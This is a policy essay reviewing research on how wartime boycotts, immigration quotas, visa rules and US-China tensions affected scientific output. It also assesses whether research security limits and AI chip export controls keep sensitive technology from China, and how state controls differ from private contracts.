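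In papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930, the share of references to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% after the First World War began in 1914, relative to references to research from home. Scientists kept citing the enemy's prewar work at the usual rate, which suggests that they did not know about the newer results, rather than that they refused to cite them. Scientists in neutral countries did not cut their references to foreign work.

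Iaria and colleagues then followed the output of 8,734 university scientists. Some fields had relied on research from the enemy camp much more than others. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' references to top research were to work from the enemy camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year, relative to the biologists. Italian physicists had relied on the enemy camp even more, and their implied loss was 55% relative to scientists who had relied only on top research from home.

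After being cut off, scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign papers lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. They also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific words that later appeared in patents.

The world war disrupted research in other ways besides delaying journals, but the estimates hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for war deaths, left out chemists (who did the most weapons work), or compared only scientists in the same field and camp. It is harder to separate the effect of losing access to papers from that of losing personal contact, because a field that relied on German papers probably also relied on visits to Germany and on training there.

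Modern restrictions mostly leave access to published papers intact, so a group in Shanghai may lose only the unpublished know-how and early news of results that come from talking to people. A loss of a third is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for today's disputes.

### Scientists who never came

The US immigration quotas of the 1920s restricted the movement of people but not the circulation of journals. The 1924 law limited yearly immigration from each country to 2% of the number of people from that country living in the United States in 1890, before most Italians, Poles and Russians had arrived. Immigration fell by more than 90% from Italy but by only 19% from Britain and Ireland. Congress wanted to keep out unskilled workers and exempted professors and students.

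The exemption did not work well. In *Immigration and Innovation*, Moser, Parsa and San (2025) traced the careers of more than 82,000 scientists listed in a 1956 directory. They estimate that by 1956 American science had lost 1,164 scientists from Eastern and Southern Europe, including about 670 who would have come as students and about 120 as professors. The law allowed both groups to come. Perhaps they did not want to move to a country that had declared their nationality undesirable, or they doubted that they could build a career there.

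To measure the effect on invention, Moser and colleagues sorted physical scientists into 646 research fields. Scientists based in Eastern or Southern Europe had been active in 332 of these before the quotas, and the other 314 served as the comparison. After 1924, US scientists took out about 30% fewer patents in those 332 fields than expected from the comparison fields. Canada had no such quotas, and Canadian scientists showed no similar decline in the same fields, so a shortage of new ideas in those fields is an unlikely explanation.

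The missing scientists' own patents explain only about 6% of the loss. Most of it came from American-born scientists. About 18% fewer of them worked in the exposed fields, and those who did produced about half as many patents each. Americans in these fields seem to have needed the foreigners, which weakens the argument that Americans will fill the places foreigners leave. Such ties broke for the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős when the United States refused to readmit him in 1954. From then until 1963, only 24% of his new co-authors were American, down from 60%.

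Two parts of this study are less certain. The count of missing scientists is based on the assumption that arrivals from Eastern and Southern Europe would have kept pace with those from the north and west. That is a bold assumption for the 1930s, when Germany was driving out its Jewish scientists. The main comparison of patents shows no statistically clear drop until 1930–32, when the Depression was under way and may have hit some fields harder than others. The Canadian figures help with this problem, but Canada may have gained from the quotas, which would make the American loss look larger by comparison.

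### Scientists who had to go home

Scientists who leave the United States can still contribute to science. Foreign students on Fulbright scholarships, which the US government sponsors, are among the J-1 visitors who must spend two years at home before they can return to the United States to work. Kahn and MacGarvie (2016), in *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, used this rule to test whether leaving harms a scientist's research. A simple comparison of scientists who leave with those who stay would not answer this question, because the best graduates probably get the most American job offers.

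In a draft paper, Kahn and MacGarvie (2008) matched 223 Fulbright scholars with 223 other foreign students who had earned doctorates in the same departments at about the same time, with the same supervisor where possible. The Fulbright scholars spent 78% of their later years outside the United States, compared with 33% for the others. Scientists in poor countries published much less than they would have in the United States, but there was no such loss in rich countries.

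Scientists in rich countries collaborated less with Americans and were less often the last author on a paper, a position usually given to the head of a laboratory. But their home countries gained, as Kahn and MacGarvie (2012) found in *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation in Science*. Fulbright scholars produced many more articles with authors in their home country, and more with both American and home-country authors. Researchers at home also cited the returning scholars more, according to *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?* (2013).

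The study's main weakness is that committees choose Fulbright scholars, so the scholars may differ in talent or ambition from the students they were matched with. Kahn and MacGarvie adjusted for each person's publications before graduation, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The sample is also small and covers people who finished their doctorates in the 1990s and early 2000s.

If the result still holds, a Chinese biologist who is turned away by the United States but finds a good post in Munich may lose little, while the American laboratory that wanted to hire her loses more.

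### The United States and China since 2016

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, made the broadest attempt to measure the recent tension. They took students' and graduates' careers from ORCID, a website where researchers post their CVs, and papers from a large publications database. A computer program guessed from people's names whether they were ethnically Chinese. The researchers then compared the years before 2016 with 2016 to 2019:

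| What they measured | Groups compared | Relative change from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a doctorate in the United States | Ethnically Chinese students and others | Down 3.5 percentage points (15%) |
| Taking a first job in the United States after an American degree | Ethnically Chinese graduates and others | Down 3.6 percentage points (4%) |
| References in Chinese papers | References to American and to British work | American share down 1.4 percentage points (6.5%) |
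| References to Chinese work | American and British papers | No clear change |
| Papers a year by scientists in the United States | Ethnically Chinese scientists and others | Down 8% |
| Papers a year by scientists in China | Those who had relied on American and on British research | No clear change |

Most students who avoided the United States still left China, and they became more likely to enrol in Britain and other English-speaking countries. The shift away from the United States was largest, at 5.7 percentage points, among students from the top tenth of universities, who presumably had the most choice. Ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States became 10% more likely to stop publishing.

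Flynn and colleagues conclude that fear and a sense of hostility caused more of the damage than formal rules did. The decline in papers also appeared among scientists with no Chinese co-authors, grants or former addresses, and among those with a Chinese surname and a Western first name, who were probably born in the West. The fall in enrolment came from universities in Republican-leaning states. At one university in a Republican-leaning state, Chinese applications for doctorates dropped by about a third relative to other applications, but at one in a Democratic-leaning state they did not. Students apply before any visa decision, so visa refusals can't directly explain that drop. This comparison covers only two universities, which is a very small sample.

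They also point out that the changes began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative and the first visa limits on Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields. This timing counts against the formal rules as the main cause, but it also counts against their own explanation. Most students who started an American doctorate in autumn 2016 had applied the previous winter, long before Donald Trump won the election, and most papers published in 2016 reported work from earlier years. Part of the early change may therefore have some other cause. The enrolment gap kept widening, to about five points by 2018, and this later growth fits their explanation better.

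The citation result is the weakest of the set, because improvements in China's own science could also explain it. Chinese papers gave about 21% of their references to American work and about 4% to British work. If those improvements had led Chinese researchers to cut both shares by 8%, the American share would have fallen by 1.7 percentage points and the British share by 0.3. The difference, 1.4 points, is the same as the effect the study attributes to tension. The main evidence against this explanation is that the two shares moved in parallel until 2015, even though Chinese science was already improving fast. The decline was also largest for recent, highly cited American papers, which may mean that Chinese scientists were losing touch with frontier research or that China was producing more of its own.

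The 8% fall in papers is better supported, because it comes from matching about 45,000 ethnically Chinese scientists to others of similar age, output and collaboration habits. Its size is still uncertain. The estimated loss was up to 6% in the 2024 version of the paper, according to Fortune (2024), and is 8% for all journals and 11% for journals published in the United States in the 2025 revision. The revision's estimate of about 92,000 fewer papers is probably too high, because it treats every paper as if it had a single author.

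*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened after NIH began asking universities about undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. It uses the publication records of more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021 to compare those who had worked with people in China with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. The output of scientists with collaborators in China declined relative to the other group's, especially when citations were taken into account. The study grouped scientists by their past collaborators rather than by their names, which are a crude guide to whether American policy affected their work.

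NIH raised concerns about 246 scientists, far too few to produce such a change by themselves. Many others must have become more cautious, or lost Chinese partners who had. The comparison is good because both groups were used to working across borders. But the timing makes it harder to isolate the effect of the investigations. The China Initiative started in the same year, and the pandemic closed China's borders from 2020 to early 2023, which would have hurt collaborations with China more than most others.

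*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese researchers who had American co-authors before the China Initiative with those who had European ones. After the initiative began, the papers of those with American co-authors declined in quality, as measured by citations, and so did the standing of their co-authors. The most productive researchers suffered most, as was also the case in the First World War.

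This seems to conflict with the finding that scientists in China who relied on American research kept publishing as before. But scientists who cite American work can still read it, while those who lose an American co-author also lose that person's skills, equipment and contacts. The data on citing scientists also end in 2019, a year after the Initiative began. American pressure seems to have harmed some Chinese research, though the harm is harder to find in China than among ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States.

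*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted in the winter of 2021–22. Flynn and colleagues cite three of the results: 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid of doing research, and 61% had considered leaving the country. People who were worried may have been more willing to answer, and considering a move is very different from making one. An earlier survey by Lee and Li, which included a comparison group, found that in 2021, 51% of Chinese scientists in the United States reported considerable fear of government surveillance, against 12% of other scientists.

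There are also signs of fear in researchers' citations. American teams as a whole kept citing Chinese research as often as before, but teams with ethnically Chinese members cited it less, and it is hard to think of a scientific reason for the difference.

### Why the numbers differ so much

These studies mostly agree on the direction of the effect, but their estimates of its size range from zero to more than half of a group's output. Part of this spread arises because percentage changes depend on the baseline. Chinese students became 15% less likely to start an American doctorate, and Chinese graduates became 4% less likely to stay afterwards, but the two falls are almost the same in percentage points. The relative falls differ because 24% of all the students in the sample started in the United States, while 85% of the graduates stayed.

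The severity of the separation explains more of the difference in losses. The war and the boycott cut most contact between the two camps for more than a decade, while American and Chinese scientists could still read one another's papers, write to each other and usually travel. An 8% loss from partial separation is therefore compatible with a loss of about a third from near-total separation.

The studies also measure different things. The quota study follows whole fields, so its 30% includes people who never arrived and Americans who moved to other subjects. The 8% covers only scientists who were already in the United States, so it leaves out students who went to Britain or Canada instead and any papers they would have written in America. But it may include some work that only moved from one scientist to another. If a Chinese-American professor stopped applying for federal grants and a colleague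 won the money, the professor's loss and the colleague's gain would both widen the measured gap, although American science as a whole might have lost little.

For the same reason, none of these figures measures how much the world as a whole lost. Some scientists whom the quotas kept out of the United States moved to Palestine and helped build the Technion, now a leading Israeli university.

### What happened when China dropped a visa requirement

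If barriers reduce joint research, removing one should increase it. From December 2023, China let citizens of a growing number of countries visit for up to 15 days without a visa, without requiring those countries to do the same for Chinese travellers. In *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration*, Cai, Liu and Wang (2025) compared the first 15 of these countries, mostly European, with 66 others whose citizens still needed visas. They counted the preprints that scientists in each country posted with Chinese co-authors each month from July 2023 to November 2024.

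Joint papers rose by about 13% in the visa-free countries relative to the rest. The effect was larger for countries far from China and for those with weaker research systems. For nearby countries and those with strong research systems, it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect was also smaller where scientists already met their Chinese colleagues at conferences, possibly because conferences serve much the same purpose as visits. A second set of papers, from biology, gave a similar result.

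The effect was already statistically clear one month after the policy began, which is suspiciously fast, since scientists rarely meet, do an experiment and write it up in a month. Visits may have helped people finish papers that were nearly done. Or the countries that China chose may have been restoring their ties faster after the pandemic anyway, since it picked them largely for diplomatic reasons and flights were still recovering. The researchers found no sign that the two groups' trends already differed, but they had only five months of data before the first countries joined. The study supports the idea that easier travel helps joint research, but 13% is not a reliable measure of how much.

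### Secrets, overlapping rules and the newest limits

All these studies count papers, patents, citations or people. If a visa refusal stops someone from taking a weapons design home, the data show the loss of a postdoc but not the protection of the design. Officials may even have wanted a fall in joint papers if the subject had military uses. To judge that, researchers would have to separate sensitive fields from harmless ones much more finely than most of these studies do. Flynn and colleagues accept that governments must weigh the harms they found against national security.

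The effects of individual rules are also difficult to separate. In 2018, the United States began a trade war with China, shortened visas for some Chinese graduate students, launched the China Initiative and started the NIH investigations. A scientist who stopped working with colleagues in Shanghai that winter may have been responding to any or all of these. Comparing Chinese with non-Chinese scientists gives only the combined effect. To isolate the effect of one rule, researchers need a group that only that rule affected. The NIH investigations come closest to meeting this condition, because they should have mattered more in fields that depend on NIH money.

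The Entity List's effect on research is hard to isolate, even though BIS adds universities on known dates and leaves others off, because it chooses them largely for their military links. The Harbin Institute of Technology, for example, differs from an ordinary Chinese university in its subjects, its funding and its students' chances of getting an American visa. If its joint papers with Americans fell after it was listed in June 2020, the cause might be the listing, Proclamation 10043 from the month before, or the pandemic. A fair comparison would need unlisted universities with similar defence work, but BIS has listed many of the obvious candidates. It might work better to compare fields that need American equipment with fields that need only a computer and published papers, because a listing should hurt the first group much more.

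Publication counts can't yet show much about the effects of the 2025 and 2026 visa changes, because many of the papers coming out now report work that began before them. Enrolment responds sooner, but slower visas, entry bans and proposed fees all arrived within about 18 months, so their effects are hard to separate. The effect of the $100,000 H-1B fee may be the easiest to isolate. If universities' hiring from abroad fell while their hiring of foreign graduates already in the country, who were exempt, held steady, the fee would be a likely reason. Researchers would still have to check how many postdocs had come on J-1 visas instead, which did not carry the fee.

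## Do the limits keep sensitive technology from rivals?

The losses to science might be worth accepting if the limits kept weapons technology from a rival's armed forces. Most of the American case for the limits starts from how China organises its research.

### Military-civil fusion and the skill that papers leave out

Under military-civil fusion, Chinese companies and universities work for the armed forces, and military technology passes to civilian industry in return. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. China's defence industry agency helps run dozens of universities, and the government designates some laboratories as defence laboratories. CSET, a Georgetown research group, studied nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contracts related to AI to find out how commercial firms and the army work together.

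American universities and companies also work for the Pentagon, but a foreign scientist may find it hard to tell which Chinese laboratories do military work. In *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) found that most of the 45 Chinese defence laboratories they examined leave "defence" out of their official English names. They want much tighter limits, but accept that Chinese institutions differ widely in how far they can or must support the military. The policy is a good reason to check a partner, but it doesn't show that every Chinese biologist works for the military.

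A partner can also learn things that never appear in a paper. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The design was public, but no laboratory got one to work from written sources alone. The ones that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. Sociologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. If building a hypersonic missile also depends on it, a rival could learn more from a year in the right American laboratory than from everything that laboratory has published.

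*Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes two researchers who trained with a Duke University professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. One visited in 2013 and the other studied with him from 2009 to 2015. Both now teach at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close military ties, and have worked on Chinese defence projects. Some of the projects' titles are partly replaced by "XXX", a common way of hiding classified work. By about 2019 the professor and Northwestern Polytechnical had a joint laboratory for aerodynamics, including hypersonic flight.

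The committee concludes that know-how "likely" reached China's military. It also says that such transfers often do not trigger export controls, because they take place as fundamental research. The case is therefore evidence both of a danger and of how little existing controls do about it.

### What the House committee counted

The House Select Committee on China relies mainly on searching publication databases for papers that credit US government funding and have a co-author in China. Its 2024 report, *CCP on the Quad*, covered a decade of federally funded work. *Fox in the Henhouse* (September 2025) covered research funded by the Pentagon, and *Containment Breach* (December 2025) covered research funded by the Energy Department.

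| Source of the money | Papers published | With Chinese co-authors | Of these, with defence-linked institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 2014–2024 | More than 8,800 | "Thousands" |
| Defense Department | June 2023–June 2025 | About 1,400 | More than 700 |
| Energy Department | June 2023–June 2025 | About 4,350 | About 2,200 |

*Divided Loyalties* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, examines institutes that American and Chinese universities run together in China and describes them as a way for China to exploit American universities. The Independent reports that several universities have closed joint programmes under Republican pressure.

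These reports establish that joint work with military-linked institutions was common and that the Pentagon funded some of it, but not that the work was illegal. The Independent points out that federal law did not prohibit research with these organisations, even though dozens of them were on government lists.

"Defence-linked" is also a broad category. The committee counts every university that China's defence industry agency helps to run, including Shanghai Jiao Tong, a huge general university. A paper by one of its mathematicians would count the same as one from a missile laboratory. Some papers from 2023 will also describe research that ended years earlier, before many of the current rules took effect.

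The most serious gap is that a count of papers cannot show what the coauthors learned from each other. The American may have taught the Chinese partner something or learned from them, or the two may never have met. To show military harm, the committee would need to trace a skill from an American laboratory to a Chinese weapon and show that China would not have got it as quickly by itself.

Its case studies try to do the first part. In one, a scientist at the Carnegie Institution of Washington also led a team in China for nine years, and the team made a breakthrough with metallic nitrogen. Chinese news articles later said the material would make a new generation of nuclear weapons. This is poor evidence, since metallic nitrogen has so far needed pressures of over a million atmospheres, and news stories often exaggerate. Documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering are better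 evidence, because they credit a 12-year partnership between an American professor and Wuhan University of Technology with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons. Official praise for a foreign partner may be inflated too, but here a Chinese state body is describing a military benefit.

Stoff and colleagues avoid the problem of the broad definition by counting only work with laboratories that China itself designates as defence laboratories. They found nearly 1,800 papers with American co-authors between January 2019 and July 2025, of which 313 credited federal funding. It is hard to see why the Pentagon should pay for such work. But they admit that co-authorship is weak evidence of the nature of a partnership. Their study also does not independently confirm the committee's Pentagon report, because Stoff and Eads supplied data for it.

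A formal post is stronger evidence of a close tie than a shared paper. In February 2026 the committee's chairman and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who had held a post at a centre in China's nuclear weapons complex. According to Mayer Brown, 31 of the professor's roughly 58 joint papers that credited the Energy Department were with that centre.

Despite their weaknesses, the reports have changed policy. The House Select Committee on China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* lists measures the Pentagon adopted from *Fox in the Henhouse*, including a ban on fundamental research awards to listed Chinese military companies.

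### How much computing power have the chip controls denied China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in October 2026 that the United States had obtained 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power. The average AI chip in China therefore provides about half as much computing power as the average chip elsewhere.

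Other recent estimates are similar. The writer Dan Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. The gap is even wider at single sites. According to Cottier's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

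None of these ratios measures the effect of the controls, because China would probably have less computing power than America even without them. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI build-out at 15–20% of American investment, which alone could produce a gap of five to seven to one. But companies can't spend money on chips they aren't allowed to buy, so some of the low spending is an effect of the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

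The nearest thing to an estimate of the controls' own effect is a comparison of two scenarios for 2027. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would roughly halve the computing power available to Chinese companies, widening the gap from six to one to twelve to one. It follows that, under the controls as enforced until this autumn, about half of those companies' computing power in 2027 would come through smuggling, remote access and H200 licences.

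Some of that was smuggled in. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, enough power for roughly a million H100s. Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia is counted in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. This mismatch is normal and includes lawful goods, but the servers that arrived this way in 2026 cost around $400,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. A few may have been licensed H200 servers.

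Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* gives a more cautious estimate for 2024–25. In those years China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The gap between the best models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Wang says American laboratories lead by six to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a lead of three to six months that is growing to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also says it could be as long as nine months. These rough judgements may not account for unreleased models.

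A follower needs less computing power than a leader because it can avoid the leader's failed experiments. Parekh says China is close behind the United States because of smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models, which Chinese developers used to train their own. American officials and companies acted against all three in November, so the next year will be a better test of the controls than the last four. Chinese companies expect to suffer, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

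Even a longer lead in the best models might not matter much to an army. Software that recognises vehicles in drone footage can run on a modest chip, and an older model may be good enough for planning supplies. The controls probably constrain guided drones less than military uses that need a lot of computing, such as running very large numbers of AI agents at once.

### Where Chinese-trained AI researchers go

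China's universities now train more leading AI researchers than any other country's. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced the authors of papers at NeurIPS, the AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. It classed about the top fifth of researchers as top-tier and took the country of their first degree as their origin:

| Top-tier AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
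| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

Most Chinese researchers who reach the United States stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed up in 2025 on 100 top Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. These were established scientists, so the rate for new graduates is probably lower. Among foreign science and engineering doctoral graduates of all nationalities, three quarters stay for at least several years, as O'Brien noted.

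So the change since 2019 seems to come more from people who never leave China than from people who return. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's main papers had never studied or worked abroad, so American visa decisions have no influence over them. Wang thinks that pay and access to computing power draw other Chinese researchers to the United States. The chip controls may therefore help American laboratories recruit, while the visa rules make recruiting harder.

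MacroPolo's count ends in 2022, and the Carnegie study came too early to show most effects of the latest American visa rules or China's limits on departures. Because of these policies, the results could be considerably different now.

### What is left to protect once results are published?

Shutting a foreign student out of discussions mostly delays her access to results that the laboratory will publish anyway. The delay is shortest in AI, where researchers often post a paper and its code as soon as they finish. Restricting discussions protects more in areas such as turbine blade manufacturing or crystal growth, where someone who has only read the paper could spend years failing to repeat the work. It also protects results that nobody plans to publish, but companies already guard those for commercial reasons.

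The case for controlling knowledge also assumes that the United States has knowledge China lacks. ASPI, an Australian defence think tank, finds that China leads research in 69 of the 74 technologies it tracks. Its ranking is based on highly cited papers, not working products, and China still can't make the best chips. But a country that is behind in a field loses more than it protects by ending contact. Wagner and Simon (2026) argue in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* that separation is making the United States less aware of China's most advanced work.

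American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but in slightly more than a quarter by the time of ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. Some of this fall must be because China found other partners as its science grew.

### Do controls create the competitor they were meant to stop?

Critics of controls say a country cut off from a foreign product will learn to make its own, and they usually cite satellites. In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites to its military export code, ITAR, partly to keep technology from China. A European manufacturer, Thales Alenia Space, then sold satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched some of them. American companies lost sales, and Congress relaxed the rules in 2013.

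Chips may be going the same way. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips had passed half of China's AI chip market by July 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that tighter controls would speed up this shift and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American computing. Chinese analysts say much the same in the state-run Global Times, though they concede that the controls partly constrain China's access to advanced computing (Tao, 2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies turning to other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on computing.

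The market share is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese chips will gain share even without improving if the United States keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China. Li also notes that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models. China had been funding a domestic chip industry since at least 2014, well before these controls, so looser rules would not necessarily persuade it to stop.

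The argument that limits send skilled people home rests on one famous case, Qian Xuesen, and many anecdotes. The Carnegie figures suggest that few top AI researchers had left by 2025. The limits probably have a larger effect by turning away prospective students.

Rhodium's scenarios allow a rough test of the substitution argument for chips. They give the American advantage in computing power in 2030 under looser and stricter controls, depending on how well China's own chip production goes:

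| | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls give the United States a bigger lead in both columns, but critics argue that these controls make the second column more likely. If the critics are completely right, strict controls cause fast growth and looser ones cause slow growth, so the US advantage in 2030 is five to one either way. Strict controls would still have given the United States a much larger lead in 2027, but it would face a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s.

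Whether the limits are worthwhile depends on how much a lead of a few years matters. Military advantages are temporary, but an army that has a new weapon first can deter a rival with the weapon or prepare a defence against it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies.

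The argument for delaying rivals has become stronger for AI. If AI systems can soon do most of the work of building better ones, a small lead could grow quickly, and a year's delay at the right moment could determine who stays ahead. Anthropic and others who want strict controls also argue that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Huang and his allies expect AI to improve more gradually, which would make a delay matter much less. Nobody can settle this from past export controls, because none of them covered a technology that might speed up its own development.

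### Few items or many people

Sullivan's slogan for the policy was "small yard, high fence", meaning strict control over a few important technologies and openness elsewhere. The Corson panel recommended a similar approach in 1982. Wagner and Simon defend a version for universities in which cooperation continues outside sensitive work. Narrow control suits advanced chips because few companies can make them and no published paper can replace them.

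The weakness of restricting particular technologies is that officials have to know in advance which ones matter. Stoff and colleagues would restrict institutions instead, forbidding work with those that belong to the military or to state arms companies, or that China officially designates for defence. A university can check a name on a list more easily than it can judge whether a new alloy will be useful in a missile. The House committee's SAFE Research Act would go further and deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with a wider group of institutions controlled by foreign adversaries.

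Screening by nationality is broader still. Representative Riley Moore, a Republican from West Virginia, proposed in 2025 to end student visas for all Chinese citizens. The House committee insists that the United States does not target people for who they are, but it joined critics of President Trump's talk of admitting 600,000 Chinese students, according to The Washington Times (2025). Supporters of broad limits argue that Chinese law can compel citizens to help the state, whatever they intended when they applied for a visa, and that interviews cannot reveal who will later come under pressure.

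The loss of sensitive technology to rivals is a real problem, but barring students by nationality is a very crude way to prevent it. Suppose that of every 1,000 Chinese doctoral students, 10 would eventually take home something of military value and 750 would stay in the United States after their studies. A ban would stop the 10, but the United States would also lose the 750, some of whom would go to work for Chinese companies that supply the army.

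## Why are state limits harder to route around than contracts?

Researchers generally have fewer lawful ways to reach the same goal when a state forbids an exchange than when a private owner does, and the easiest way is usually harder. If a state banned Chinese doctoral students, a laboratory that wanted to hire one would have almost no other options. If the same laboratory disliked a clause in the Heidelberg hospital's contract, it could bargain, look for similar cells elsewhere or send someone to work in Heidelberg. The difference is in the alternatives available, not in how harsh the terms are. Even a contract that gives the supplier a veto over every paper is easy to avoid if another supplier sets no conditions.

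### Six differences

| | Private contract | State control |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The parties who signed | Everyone within the state's jurisdiction |
| Can a laboratory buy consent? | Often, at some price | Hardly ever |
| Penalty for breach | Usually compensation for the owner's loss | Fines, export bans and prison |
| Reach across borders | Wherever the owner can sue the signatory | Wherever American goods go, for export controls; only the country's own border, for visas |
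| Substitutes | Whatever another owner will supply | The same rule often covers them too |
| Review by a court | Full | Very limited for licences, listings and visa refusals |

Under the rule of privity, a contract creates duties only for those who made it. If a repository in Virginia holds a similar cell line, the Heidelberg hospital can't stop it from supplying the laboratory, because the repository never promised the hospital anything. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, applies to far more people. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* begins its list of offences with "No person may", and the list includes helping someone else to break the rules and knowingly financing, forwarding or servicing goods involved in a breach. A researcher who wanted to ignore a refusal would therefore need a shipping agent, a bank and perhaps a repair technician all willing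 to take the same risk.

Owners can also change their minds for money. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, a right will end up with whoever values it most, regardless of who held it first. If the hospital would pay up to $20,000 to keep its cells away from a competitor in Shanghai, and the American laboratory would pay up to $50,000 to send them there, any payment between those two figures leaves both better off. Real bargaining takes time and lawyers' fees, so some of these deals fail. But a BIS official has no similar reason to agree. The official doesn't own the goods and can't keep the money, but may get the blame if the goods end up in a missile factory. The 2018 Act forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application. An applicant can offer safeguards, such as a locked room or a promise of inspections, and that sometimes works.

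A party to a contract may also break it and pay damages. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't. Economists later developed this into the theory of efficient breach, which holds that if breaking a promise gains you more than it costs the other side, you can compensate them in full and still profit. The theory suits sales of grain better than transfers of patients' cells, because money can't restore a patient's trust. German law also generally lets the hospital demand performance instead of damages.

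Export penalties are meant to outweigh the gains from a violation. A fine of twice the value of a transaction will normally exceed any profit on it. In April 2026 a Californian manufacturer settled with BIS over brushes worth about $400,000, sold through distributors to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) puts the penalty at $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods, although BIS suspended it. BIS reports about $324 million in penalties for 2025, against about $16 million in 2024. Even so, a senior enforcement official called the fines "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. A large company may be able to treat a fine as a business cost, but money can't offset a professor's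 prison sentence or easily restore a university's right to export. According to BIS's *Penalties*, it is also unlawful for anyone else to take part in a covered export with a person whose export privileges BIS has denied.

### Why courts rarely help

If the hospital and the laboratory disagree about a clause, a judge can decide who is right without giving either side's interpretation special weight. A dispute with BIS is very different because the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts export controls from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which universities have challenged visa rules. The president must explain planned changes in the regulations to two congressional committees, but the government doesn't have to consult the public. BIS can therefore close a workaround before the people using it can object.

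The two exceptions concern penalties. For example, BIS must offer a hearing before it imposes a civil fine, so a university that BIS fines has better procedural rights than one that is refused a licence. BIS can still issue a temporary order denying a person's export privileges for up to 180 days without hearing from them first.

Courts have little role in these restrictions, as Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, found. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in July 2020 for using forced labour, which the company denied. It sued, arguing that the 2018 Act lets the department list foreign parties to counter threats such as weapons programmes and terrorism, but not to protect human rights. The relevant section does mention only threats such as weapons programmes and terrorism. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit,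 a federal appeals court, nevertheless refused to suspend the listing.

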